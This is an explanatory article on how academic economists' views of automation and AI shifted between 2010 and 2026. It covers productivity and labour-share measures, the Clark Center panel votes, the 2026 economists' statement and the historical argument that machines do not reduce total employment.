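# How academic economists changed their views on automation and AI, 2010 to 2026

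## How economists think about automation, and how their opinions are recorded

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Economists study it because it can make a country richer while making some of its workers poorer. Between 2010 and 2026, their focus shifted from industrial robots and office software to AI systems that write, program and do research, and academic economists revised some of their opinions about automation but kept others. Identifying which opinions changed requires defining some terms, because economists who seem to disagree are often talking about different quantities.

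### The basic terms

Automation usually applies to tasks and only rarely to whole jobs. A firm that buys an excavator has automated digging, but it still needs someone to drive the machine, plan the trench and deal with the client. Many of the models economists now use reflect this by treating output as the result of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

Productivity is output compared with the inputs that produced it, and there are two common ways to measure it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains them in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* using three imaginary trench-diggers. Alice has ten workers who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob has two workers who dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity (output per hour worked) is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight more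 workers, so Bob's total inputs are the same as Alice's. Their total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, is therefore equal. Carlos has two workers and the same excavator but digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is higher than Bob's, perhaps because he schedules better or has more skilled drivers.

For a whole economy, statisticians work out TFP growth by subtraction, using a method that Robert Solow published in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets it out roughly as follows:

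TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and capital's share is 40%. Capital accounts for 1.6 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 0.8 points of TFP growth. Output per hour grew by 2%, and more than half of that gain came from giving workers more equipment. A country that spends heavily on data centres could raise output per hour a good deal with little TFP growth. TFP growth is also a rough measure of technology, because it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale, and the arithmetic assumes competitive markets.

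The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If a bakery's income is $100 and $60 goes to staff, its labour share is 60%. The official US series covers businesses outside farming. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 65.8% in early 1947, according to an older Bureau note, though later revisions make the two figures only roughly comparable. The share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of output per hour. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly compensation, after inflation, rose 1.0%.

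Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, treat wages as the price side of labour demand and the number of jobs as the quantity side. The two need not move together. For example, a translator whose agency halves her rates after buying translation software still counts as employed. An economist who expects automation to leave total employment unchanged may still expect it to cut many people's pay.

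Unemployment and labour force participation are even easier to confuse. US statisticians count a person as unemployed only if she has no job, has actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*. Someone who loses a job and stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labour force. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, therefore falls.

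The US figures for November 2026 show the difference. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The participation rate fell to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). None of this points to automation in particular. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, recent job growth was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising, and an ageing population lowers participation regardless of automation.

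Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the idea from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, and add that the change would happen much faster. They mention growth in real output of at least 30% a year as one threshold. Because the definition depends on economic effects, an AI system that matched people at every mental task (the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could still fall short of it if firms were slow to use the system. Some economists define the term more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves it for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. An economist could think transformative AI fairly likely on Karnofsky's definition and very unlikely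 on the stricter one, so a quoted probability means little unless the reader knows which definition the economist used.

### Whose opinions

An academic economist is someone whose main job is university research, usually in an economics department or business school, and who publishes for other economists. Surveys define the group differently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) drew its economists from people who had published on AI and economics, speakers at major conferences on the subject, and faculty at the top 100 economics departments. This group includes both people who study AI and people who do not, and those who study it may have chosen the subject because they already thought it important. The survey kept four other groups separate from the economists: AI company staff, think tank researchers, forecasters with a proven record of accuracy,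 and the general public.

Business economists work for banks, companies and trade associations. Their best-known US body is the National Association for Business Economics. The team that analysed its February 2026 policy survey (NABE, 2026) included economists from Mastercard, Google and the University of Arkansas. Business economists tend to study the next recession or interest-rate decision, and seldom need to forecast as far ahead as 2050.

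AI companies employ economists too. They see usage data that outsiders lack, and their employer has an interest in what they conclude, but they do not necessarily repeat its views. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Karger and colleagues also found that the differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. It is still worth keeping the groups separate, partly because some people now belong to two. Anton Korinek, one of the most active academic writers on transformative AI, is a professor at the University of Virginia on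 leave at Anthropic.

Most of these opinions reach the public through journalists, whose reports can alter them. In *'We are driving in the fog'*, published in Fortune in July, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote that hundreds of economists had admitted to "flying blind" on AI, and credited the remark about fog to Korinek. The organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), attributes that remark to Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. It was his own comment and not part of what the hundreds of economists had signed.

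### Four kinds of record

Polls are the closest thing to a continuous record of economists' opinions. The most useful for this subject come from the University of Chicago's Clark Center for Global Markets, which runs standing panels of more than 80 US and European economists, formerly known as the IGM panels. The centre gives panellists a set statement to respond to, and they may add comments, as the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page describes. They say how strongly they agree or disagree and how confident they are. The centre also publishes results weighted by each respondent's confidence.

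A standing panel lets a reader compare the same people's views at different dates, to the extent that the membership stays the same and the statements match, which they often do not. Since September 2022 the centre has allowed only two words for the size of an effect: "substantial", for one large enough to matter, and "measurable", for one whose direction is clear though experts might dispute its size. Votes on older, looser wordings are therefore hard to compare with newer ones. Agreement with a statement also doesn't show how many jobs or how much growth the respondent has in mind. Newspaper polls have the further weakness of being small. The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and in a group of that size one person's change of mind moves a result by about six points.

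Numerical forecasts show how large an effect economists expect. Karger and colleagues asked for all-things-considered forecasts of growth, participation and other variables in 2030 and 2050. They then asked for the same forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. The answers can distinguish economists who doubt that the technology will arrive from those who think it will arrive and change little. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 for decades, however, so a careless one has no consequences for the respondent. A single survey also records opinion at only one date, so it cannot show whether opinion has changed.

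Papers and models make up by far the largest part of the record and are the easiest to misread. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, which its author may think improbable. Economists met at Stanford in September 2025 for a conference on transformative AI. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, recounts that the organisers told the authors to suspend disbelief, assume that the technology existed and think through the consequences. So if a paper from the conference has wages collapsing, that is not evidence that its author expects them to. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek gives a similar reason for his own work, saying that the timing is deeply uncertain but the stakes are large enough to justify the analysis.

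Some papers do contain an estimate that the author will defend as a forecast. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is one, though it could be dated to 2024, when he circulated it, or 2025, when a journal published it. Papers are much better evidence of which possibilities economists thought worth modelling than of how likely they thought them. For example, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) sorts the economics of AI into three overlapping generations. The earliest treats AI as a cheap source of prediction, the next puts it into models of tasks, and the latest deals with generative and transformative AI.

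Signed statements have the opposite fault, because it is clear who endorses them but they contain little detail. The main example is "We Must Act Now", which Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Korinek and Cunningham organised in July 2026. Signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now. The list began with more than 200 names, including 16 Nobel laureates, and soon approached 2,000.

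Axios, in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), attributed the broad agreement to the statement's "tight and vague" wording. Because the statement uses "may" and "could", someone who puts the chance of such a transformation at 5% can sign as honestly as someone who puts it at 80%. The signatories also include the historian Niall Ferguson and the investor Reid Hoffman, so the total is not a count of economists. People can decline to sign for different reasons. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the statement and objected to its call for policymakers to steer a technology they do not yet understand, but he granted that AI might have big effects.

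### Four questions that people run together

"What do economists think about automation?" is really at least four questions. What did automation do to jobs and pay in the past? What is AI doing to them now? What will it probably do? And what would it do if it became far more capable than it is? Evidence on one bears on the others only loosely. An economist may be confident that two centuries of machinery left total employment intact, see little effect of AI in current data, expect modest effects by 2030, and still think that machines able to do nearly everything would push wages down. These four opinions are consistent, and new evidence could change any one of them and leave the rest standing. (What governments ought to do is a separate matter again, and it was the one that divided Cochrane from Acemoglu, who signed.)

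Press reports that economists have changed their minds often compare answers to different questions. Brynjolfsson helped write the July statement, which warned that AI could displace workers on a large scale. In August he said there was still no sign of economy-wide job destruction and that an AI "job apocalypse" was unlikely. These remarks circulated under the headline *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), where "now" implies that he had changed his mind. But the two positions are compatible, because the July statement concerned what could happen, while the August remarks concerned current data and the most likely outcome.

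Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, made a similar distinction himself. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) argued that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did in his day. That claim is about what current systems can do in one small office. He treated whether AI should replace such staff as a different and more important question, and he described the wider risks to workers as real possibilities, "albeit not certainties".

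### Timeline, 2010 to December 2026

- 2010: Acemoglu and David Autor circulated *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, a working paper that analyses the labour market task by task.
- Late 2011: The US labour share reached a low of 56.0%, before a partial recovery.
- 2014: The Chicago panel voted on statements about automation, employment and wages.
- 2017: The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of AI. The volume from it appeared in 2019.
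- 2018: Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published their model of automation and new tasks in the *American Economic Review*.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 2024: *Science* published estimates by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of how many US jobs language models could affect, and Acemoglu circulated *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*.
- 2025: Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In September the NBER held its conference on transformative AI.
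- March 2026: Karger and colleagues published their survey of economists and four other groups.
- 13 July 2026: Brynjolfsson and his co-organisers released "We Must Act Now".
- 5 November 2026: The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported the lowest US labour share on record.
- 4 December 2026: The Bureau reported a fall in both payrolls and the unemployment rate for November.

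## What the expert polls show, 2014 to 2026

In April 2026 the New York Times ran an article on economists' views of AI and jobs, which the Oman Observer republished as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). That headline is stronger than the article, which described a "subtle change" in economists' views. Most still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but they had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago dated his own shift to late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step before answering.

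The article draws on a handful of interviews and on the forecasting survey by Karger and colleagues, which had just come out. Reporters tend to call people who study AI, so interviews are poor evidence of how many economists have changed their minds. The Clark Center's polls are a separate check, because none of the people quoted in the article was on the centre's US panel in 2026. The panel has voted on automation since 2014, so its votes help test both claims in the headline, that economists used to dismiss the threat and that they have stopped.

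### How the panel votes

The US panel consists of senior professors at the country's most elite research universities. The Initiative on Global Markets (2014), which ran the panel at the time, chose them to cover the main fields of economics and to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some are Nobel laureates or former members of the President's Council of Economic Advisers. Most work on topics other than automation.

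Faculty at the Chicago centre write each statement. They usually send the panel a draft first, so that members can object to the wording, and then email the final version. Panellists answer in their own time and may consult anything they like.

Economists with no firm view can vote "uncertain" if they know the subject but find the evidence on that exact claim ambiguous, or "no opinion" if they feel unqualified to vote. They can therefore be very confident in a vote of "uncertain". When Caroline Hoxby of Stanford voted "uncertain" on AI and growth in 2023, she rated her confidence at 10 out of 10 and wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain." The counts below leave out people who gave no opinion or did not answer.

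In the weighted results, a vote with a confidence rating of 10 counts ten times as much as one with a rating of 1. In the 2023 US vote on growth, the ratings total 79 for the 18 people who agreed, 87 for the 19 who were uncertain, and 7 for the one who disagreed. The weighted share agreeing is 79 out of 173, or 46%, compared with 47% in a simple count. Weighting makes about as little difference to the other votes in this series that allow the comparison.

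The table gives weighted shares for the statements on jobs, pay and growth. The figures for 2014, 2017 and 2023 come from adding up the published votes and ratings, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from the centre's summaries. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Date | Panel | Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2014 | US | Automation has not historically reduced US employment | 88% | 8% | 4% |
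| Feb 2014 | US | IT and automation are a central reason for stagnant median wages | 43% | 30% | 28% |
| Sept 2017 | US | Robots and AI are likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially, with institutions and training fixed | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| 2023 | US | Ten years of AI use will substantially raise income growth in the following two decades | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| 2023 | Europe | Same statement | 42% | 53% | 5% |
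| Late 2025 | US | AI will substantially raise income growth over the next ten years | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Late 2025 | Europe | Same statement | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| May 2026 | US | AI will substantially raise unemployment rates over the next ten years | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| May 2026 | US | AI will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers over the next ten years | 51% | 36% | 13% |

### Jobs and unemployment

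In February 2014 the US panel voted on the statement "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." Of the 38 voters, 34 agreed, eight of them strongly. Three were uncertain, and only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed. Three of the four who did not agree were among ten economists who had recently joined the panel. Of the 28 longer-standing members, 27 agreed.

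Comments from those who agreed show that they were thinking of the long run. On whether automation had reduced employment, David Autor of MIT wrote, "Temporarily yes. Over the long run, no." Oliver Hart of Harvard wrote that displaced workers had found jobs elsewhere, and Robert Shimer of Chicago wrote that some workers had lost jobs even though net employment had not fallen.

On the same day the panel voted on whether information technology and automation were "a central reason why median wages have been stagnant" in the US over the previous decade. Fifteen agreed, 13 were uncertain and 9 disagreed. Several of those who disagreed named other causes, such as trade or the cost of health care. The two votes, which covered only past effects, show that in 2014 these economists were close to unanimous that automation had not reduced the number of jobs, but divided over whether it had held down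 pay.

In September 2017, the Clark Center asked its US and European panels whether they agreed that, "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed", the spread of robots and AI was likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially in advanced countries. *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* records 16 votes in agreement, 12 uncertain and 9 against. The Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel* later asked the same question with an Australian focus.

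The European panel was also divided, with nearly a quarter of its members uncertain, according to the Chicago Booth Review's *If Robots Take Our Jobs, Will They Make It Up to Us?* Christopher Pissarides of the London School of Economics strongly disagreed, arguing that jobs often move between sectors without unemployment rising much. Jordi Galí of Universitat Pompeu Fabra agreed, at least for the short run, unless demand was growing at the same time.

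Panellists were much surer that the gains would be large enough to compensate the losers. In the US, 33 of 37 agreed and nobody disagreed, though many added that they did not expect governments to pay the compensation.

The centre publishes each vote by name, so readers can follow individuals from 2014 to 2017. Of the 34 who agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment, 12 agreed in 2017 that robots and AI would substantially raise long-term unemployment, 8 were uncertain and 8 disagreed. The other 6 did not vote on the 2017 statement, three of them because they were no longer on the list. The 12 who agreed were 43% of the 28 in this group who voted in 2017, the same share as in the whole panel. Of the four who had not agreed in 2014, two agreed in 2017 and two were uncertain. Four people are too few for a real comparison, but there is no sign that panellists' views on the past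 effects of automation predicted their views on its future effects.

This isn't evidence that 12 economists changed their minds, because someone can hold both opinions. The 2014 statement was about total employment in the past, while the 2017 one was about long spells of unemployment in the future if institutions and training did not adapt. Hart agreed with both. In 2017 he wrote that unemployment might rise at first but perhaps not in the long term, which is close to what he had written about the past. Larry Samuelson of Yale also agreed with both, and added in 2017 that suitable institutions and retraining could soften the effect considerably. William Nordhaus of Yale strongly disagreed with the 2017 statement, but only for "at least the next 20 years", after which he thought the answer would depend on how AI developed.

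Some panellists thought the assumption skewed the 2017 result. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin, in comments the Clark Center published with the European votes, objected that ruling out a response from the labour market and training "loads the question in direction of unemployment". Richard Thaler of Chicago could not see why anyone would create new tools and then not learn to use them.

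The US panel next voted on unemployment in May 2026, a month after the New York Times article. It considered whether use of AI "over the next ten years" would bring "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". Weighted by confidence, 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two thirds were uncertain, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026). Aaron Edlin of Berkeley gave a typical reason for uncertainty, that past innovations had not raised unemployment but this time could be different.

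Agreement that the technology would raise unemployment thus fell from 43% to 9% while AI became far more capable. But the 2026 statement was harder to agree with, so the fall does not show that economists became less worried. It did not assume that institutions would stay the same, and it used "will" instead of "is likely to". It also concerned the overall unemployment rate within ten years, whereas the 2017 statement concerned the number of people out of work for long periods and set no date. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so a rise in "uncertain" accounts for almost all of the fall in agreement.

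Many panellists who would not predict higher unemployment expected other harm, so a vote of "uncertain" on the unemployment rate is compatible with a good deal of worry about workers. In his Clark Center response, Erik Hurst of Chicago commented that worker-displacing technologies have historically lowered participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought lower participation the more likely outcome this time. Hoynes was more confident that wages at the lower end would fall than that unemployment would rise. In late 2025, the Clark Center put a near-identical statement to its European panel and received similar comments. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but wrote that he "firmly" believed labour force participation would fall.

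Neither half of the headline fits these votes well. In 2017, the economists who expected a substantial rise in long-term unemployment outnumbered those who did not by 16 to 9, so the panel was hardly dismissive. In 2026, few predicted such a rise. The article's milder wording fits better, since someone who takes a possibility seriously without expecting it would probably vote "uncertain". However, the dismissiveness the reporter described was mostly a response to events after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, such as rising unemployment among young graduates. The US panel voted on unemployment only in 2017 and 2026, so its votes would not show whether members became dismissive and then changed their minds again in between.

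### Growth

The polls on growth were held closer together, and their results barely differ. The 2023 statement was that ten years of AI use would make real income per person grow substantially faster in America and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades". The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* lists 18 US panellists who agreed, 19 who were uncertain and one, Nordhaus, who disagreed. In the European panel's votes, which the Clark Center also published, 17 agreed, 21 were uncertain and Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed.

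Panellists also voted on a companion statement that AI would do substantially more for growth than the internet had over the previous two decades. On the US panel, 8 agreed, 5 disagreed and 25 were uncertain. Part of the uncertainty was about how much the internet had done for growth, which Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute gave as his reason for voting "uncertain" on the European panel.

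The Clark Center asked its panels about growth again in late 2025, in *AI and Growth*. By then AI companies had released reasoning models of the kind that persuaded Imas, and the largest technology firms were planning to spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the US panel agreed, the same as in 2023. In Europe the share rose from 42% to 44%. Uncertainty fell by about three points on both panels.

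The period covered by the statement had changed, however. In 2023, Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley worked out that it referred to growth between 2033 and 2053, whereas the 2025 version covered the next ten years. Equal support for a claim about a much nearer period suggests that the panel had become somewhat more optimistic about how soon AI would raise growth. The size of the shift is hard to judge, because not everyone read the 2023 statement as Eichengreen did. Bloom objected that ten years was "far too fast for any big invention to change GDP", although the statement allowed for thirty.

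Panellists also disagreed about what counts as an increase. John Vickers of Oxford took the 2023 statement to mean faster growth than in a world without AI, and agreed. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona also agreed with the statement on that reading, but was uncertain whether growth would be faster than in recent decades. The word "substantial" was open to interpretation too, so two economists with similar forecasts could have voted differently. Blanchard, who had moved from "uncertain" to "agree" by 2025, thought it more likely than not that AI would add half a percentage point or more to annual productivity growth. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD, a business school in France, also expected higher growth, but "by an amount which is not that large".

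The totals were stable, but some economists changed their views in opposite directions. Blanchard became more optimistic, while Daron Acemoglu of MIT went from "uncertain" in 2023 to doubting that the increase would be substantial. He argued in 2025 that the applications needed for large gains did not exist yet, and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. The US panel's overall vote on growth stayed about the same after two years of rapid technical progress, although ten names on its late 2025 list were not on the 2023 one.

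### Skilled workers

The US panel considered identically worded statements about AI's effect on educated workers in 2023 and May 2026. One was that AI would, within ten years, have a "negative impact" on the earning power of "substantial numbers of high-skilled workers" in advanced countries. Another was that AI would bring "substantially greater uncertainty about the likely returns to investment in education".

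The comments the Clark Center published in 2023 are mostly hedged. Acemoglu wrote that the evidence so far did not show AI taking over the tasks of highly skilled workers. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT expected the most skilled to gain and the moderately skilled to lose. Steven Kaplan of Chicago recalled that spreadsheets had increased demand for financial analysts. The Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* reported that Christopher Udry of Northwestern, who voted "agree", still expected some specialities to benefit.

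In May 2026, 51% of the US panel agreed with the statement on earnings, weighted by confidence, and 13% disagreed. On returns to education, 69% agreed. The Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) described the panel as "most certain that AI will create uncertainty". The earnings result is more striking because no other statement about AI harming workers won a majority of the US panel. The 2023 comments cannot show whether 51% was a rise, because only some panellists write comments.

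Ivan Werning of MIT argued in 2026 that AI that can do skilled work has much the same effect as an increase in the supply of skilled workers, which lowers their pay unless demand grows as well. He thought demand might grow, and he described his confidence as low. Chad Syverson of Chicago noted that the early studies showed no sign of such an effect, though he thought it possible in theory. Acemoglu thought that high-skilled people who lost their jobs might adapt better and take work from less-skilled workers, who would then bear the losses. The majority on this statement was therefore judging what AI was likely to do before there was much data to support that judgment.

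An economist could also agree with the statement while expecting the average high-skilled worker to gain, because "substantial numbers" of lawyers or programmers could still lose income. Shimer agreed, and explained that AI would hurt some high-skilled workers and help others.

A 2026 survey by the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site Indeed, is further evidence that concern was moving towards educated workers. The lab surveyed a mixed panel of academic and business economists and, unlike the Clark Center, asked directly about changes of opinion. Of those who answered, 61% had raised their assessment of AI's potential to displace college-educated workers at least somewhat over the past year. This is the best survey evidence here of an actual shift, though it relies on people's memory of their earlier views and the sample includes business economists. About half the panel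 thought AI would widen the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled wages, and nobody thought it would narrow the gap significantly.

The choice of questions supports the same conclusion, because it shows what economists thought worth discussing, regardless of how they voted. The Chicago faculty who write the statements asked about median wages in 2014 and robots in 2017. From 2023 they asked about high-skilled earnings and the value of education.

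### How much weight forty votes can bear

Only about 40 people vote in each poll. If they were a random sample of economists and split evenly, the margin of error would be roughly 15 points either way, far more than the changes on growth between 2023 and 2025. The 34-point gap between the two votes on unemployment is larger, but it is probably due to the wording of the questions. The sample is also not random, because the centre picks well-known people at a few universities. They may be better informed than the typical economist or slower to change their minds, and the votes can't show which.

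The panel's membership has also changed. Ten of the 45 members listed in February 2014 had left by May 2026, and ten new ones had replaced them. Those who left included Angus Deaton and Bengt Holmström, two of the 12 who agreed in both 2014 and 2017. The available results for the later polls are totals, so the effect of new members cannot be separated from changes of mind among the old ones. The Initiative on Global Markets once invited its original panellists to say which past votes they would now cast differently. Several did, and the website shows their new votes beside the old ones, but the charts still show the original result.

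The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) polled a smaller group of 16 economists, and the results looked different. One of them, Bharat Chandar, co-wrote the 2025 paper on falling employment among young workers. Five expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected a net gain, according to Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. The five were Acemoglu, Chandar, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers. Only these five thought AI was more likely to replace workers than to complement them. Everyone who answered expected AI to raise productivity.

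A third of the Journal's respondents expected job losses, the month after only 9% of the Chicago panel had predicted a substantial rise in unemployment. Chandar's account of his own answer explains much of the difference. The Journal's question gave no date, so he considered a horizon of about 50 years. He took "net job losses" to mean lower labour force participation among prime-age adults, though he accepted that others might have thought of hours or wages. He also held everything else fixed, leaving out wars and government bans on data centres, and believes that most economists make projections this way.

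Chandar predicted job losses for a fairly benign reason. People tend to choose more leisure as they become richer, which economists call the income effect. He expects AI to make goods cheaper and to give people more income from capital, through their own investments or government payments, so that fewer of them will need a job to live decently. He does not think it likely that most people will be unable to find work. The five who predicted job losses also include Acemoglu, whose comments in the Chicago poll a month earlier blamed the way companies currently design and deploy AI.

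Chandar suspects that some of the eight who answered "no change" meant a very small effect, and that others thought the effect was too uncertain to predict. The second group could have voted "uncertain" in a Clark Center poll.

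## The argument that technology does not reduce total employment

The 34 Chicago panellists who agreed in 2014 that automation had not historically reduced US employment were restating an old view. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace it from the eighteenth century in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, and find that by the early 1900s most economists agreed that new machines displace workers for a time but make them better off in the long run. In October 2012, Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard wrote in Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead* that economists had by and large been right to predict that people who lost work to machines would find other jobs, perhaps after a long and painful adjustment, though the article's summary added, "but for how much longer?"

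The argument behind this view has five steps:

1. Automation lowers the cost of producing something.
2. The saving reaches people as lower prices, higher wages or higher profits, so someone has more money to spend.
3. They spend it, on the same product or on others.
4. The extra spending creates work for people.
5. Workers who lost their jobs move into that work, and total employment recovers.

Economists often defend this argument by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every hour a machine works is an hour lost to people. In fact the amount of work depends on how much people buy, which tends to rise as goods get cheaper. But someone can worry about automation without committing the fallacy, because the amount of work may not grow by enough, or machines may do the additional work.

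### One industry and the whole economy

Automation can add or remove jobs in an industry, depending on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5%.

Suppose a shirt industry has 100 workers, who each make ten shirts a day for a daily wage of $100. Labour is the only cost and firms compete, so a shirt sells for $10. New machines that cost almost nothing then double each worker's output, and the price halves to $5. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *e*, sales grow by a factor of 2^*e*. Each shirt needs half as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2, or 2^(*e* − 1).

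| | Shirts sold per day | Workers | Daily spending on shirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 1,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | $7,071 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 2,000 | 100 | $10,000 |
| After, elasticity 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 | $14,142 |

Employment in the industry rises by about 41% at an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by about 29% at 0.5. Total employment also depends on how customers change their other spending. At 0.5, customers spend $2,929 a day less on shirts. If they spend that money on other things, and other industries also employ one person for every $100 of sales, those industries gain 29 jobs, as many as the shirt industry lost. At 1.5, customers spend $4,142 a day more on shirts and that much less on other things, so the shirt industry gains 41 jobs and other industries lose 41. On these assumptions, the elasticity affects which industries people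 work in but not total employment.

This result depends on its assumptions, though. A monopolist that kept the price at $10 would sell the same 1,000 shirts with 50 workers and make $5,000 a day in profit, which its owners might save. Customers might spend their $2,929 on something that takes few workers to produce. And the 29 redundant shirt workers have to be able to do the new jobs, get to them and accept the wages.

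### Farms, looms and cash machines

The usual historical example is farming, which employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). As food became cheaper, households spent a shrinking share of their income on it, so farming resembles the shirt industry with an elasticity of 0.5. They spent the difference on other things, including restaurant meals, haircuts and other services that technology had barely changed. Autor notes that this maintains total employment only if people do not readily give up such services in favour of whatever machines have made cheap.

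He also considers whether people eventually run out of things to buy. An average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people would not choose to do so. Workers took part of the gain as free time. In the figures that Mokyr and his co-authors cite, annual hours per worker in the rich industrial countries fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. The claim that employment recovered is therefore about the number of people with jobs, not the hours each of them worked.

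After 1815, factories quickly destroyed the jobs of Britain's handloom weavers and frame knitters, but Mokyr and colleagues find no evidence that machinery caused large-scale unemployment. The machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries that economists of the day had not foreseen, and a weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators.

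Bank tellers are the best-known recent case. The number of cash machines in the US rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet teller jobs grew from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010. Autor, drawing on the economist James Bessen, explains that each branch needed over a third fewer tellers and so was cheaper to run, and banks opened over 40% more branches in cities. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards.

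The bank teller example is weaker evidence than its popularity suggests. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, tellers fell as a share of all workers, and the figures stop before most customers could bank by phone. Autor himself warns against treating the example as typical. By contrast, the US had 350,000 switchboard operators in 1950, and their job "just went away", as the economics blog Conversable Economist put it in March 2026. Total employment grew in both periods, so the outcome for one occupation is poor evidence for or against the general argument.

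### Slow adjustment and lower pay

The argument does not specify when employment will recover. David Ricardo had thought machinery was good for everyone, but he added a chapter to the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that it was often very harmful to workers. He thought investment in machines could use up money that would otherwise have paid wages, though he expected demand for labour to rise again in the long run. Mokyr and his co-authors cite an estimate that real wages in Britain rose by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. They write that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

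Total employment can return to its old level after a trade declines even if none of the displaced workers finds a better job. The recovery may come only from their children finding other work. Ewan Clague, an American labour economist who expected displacement to continue, wrote in 1935 that the surplus of older workers would in time "be eliminated by age and death".

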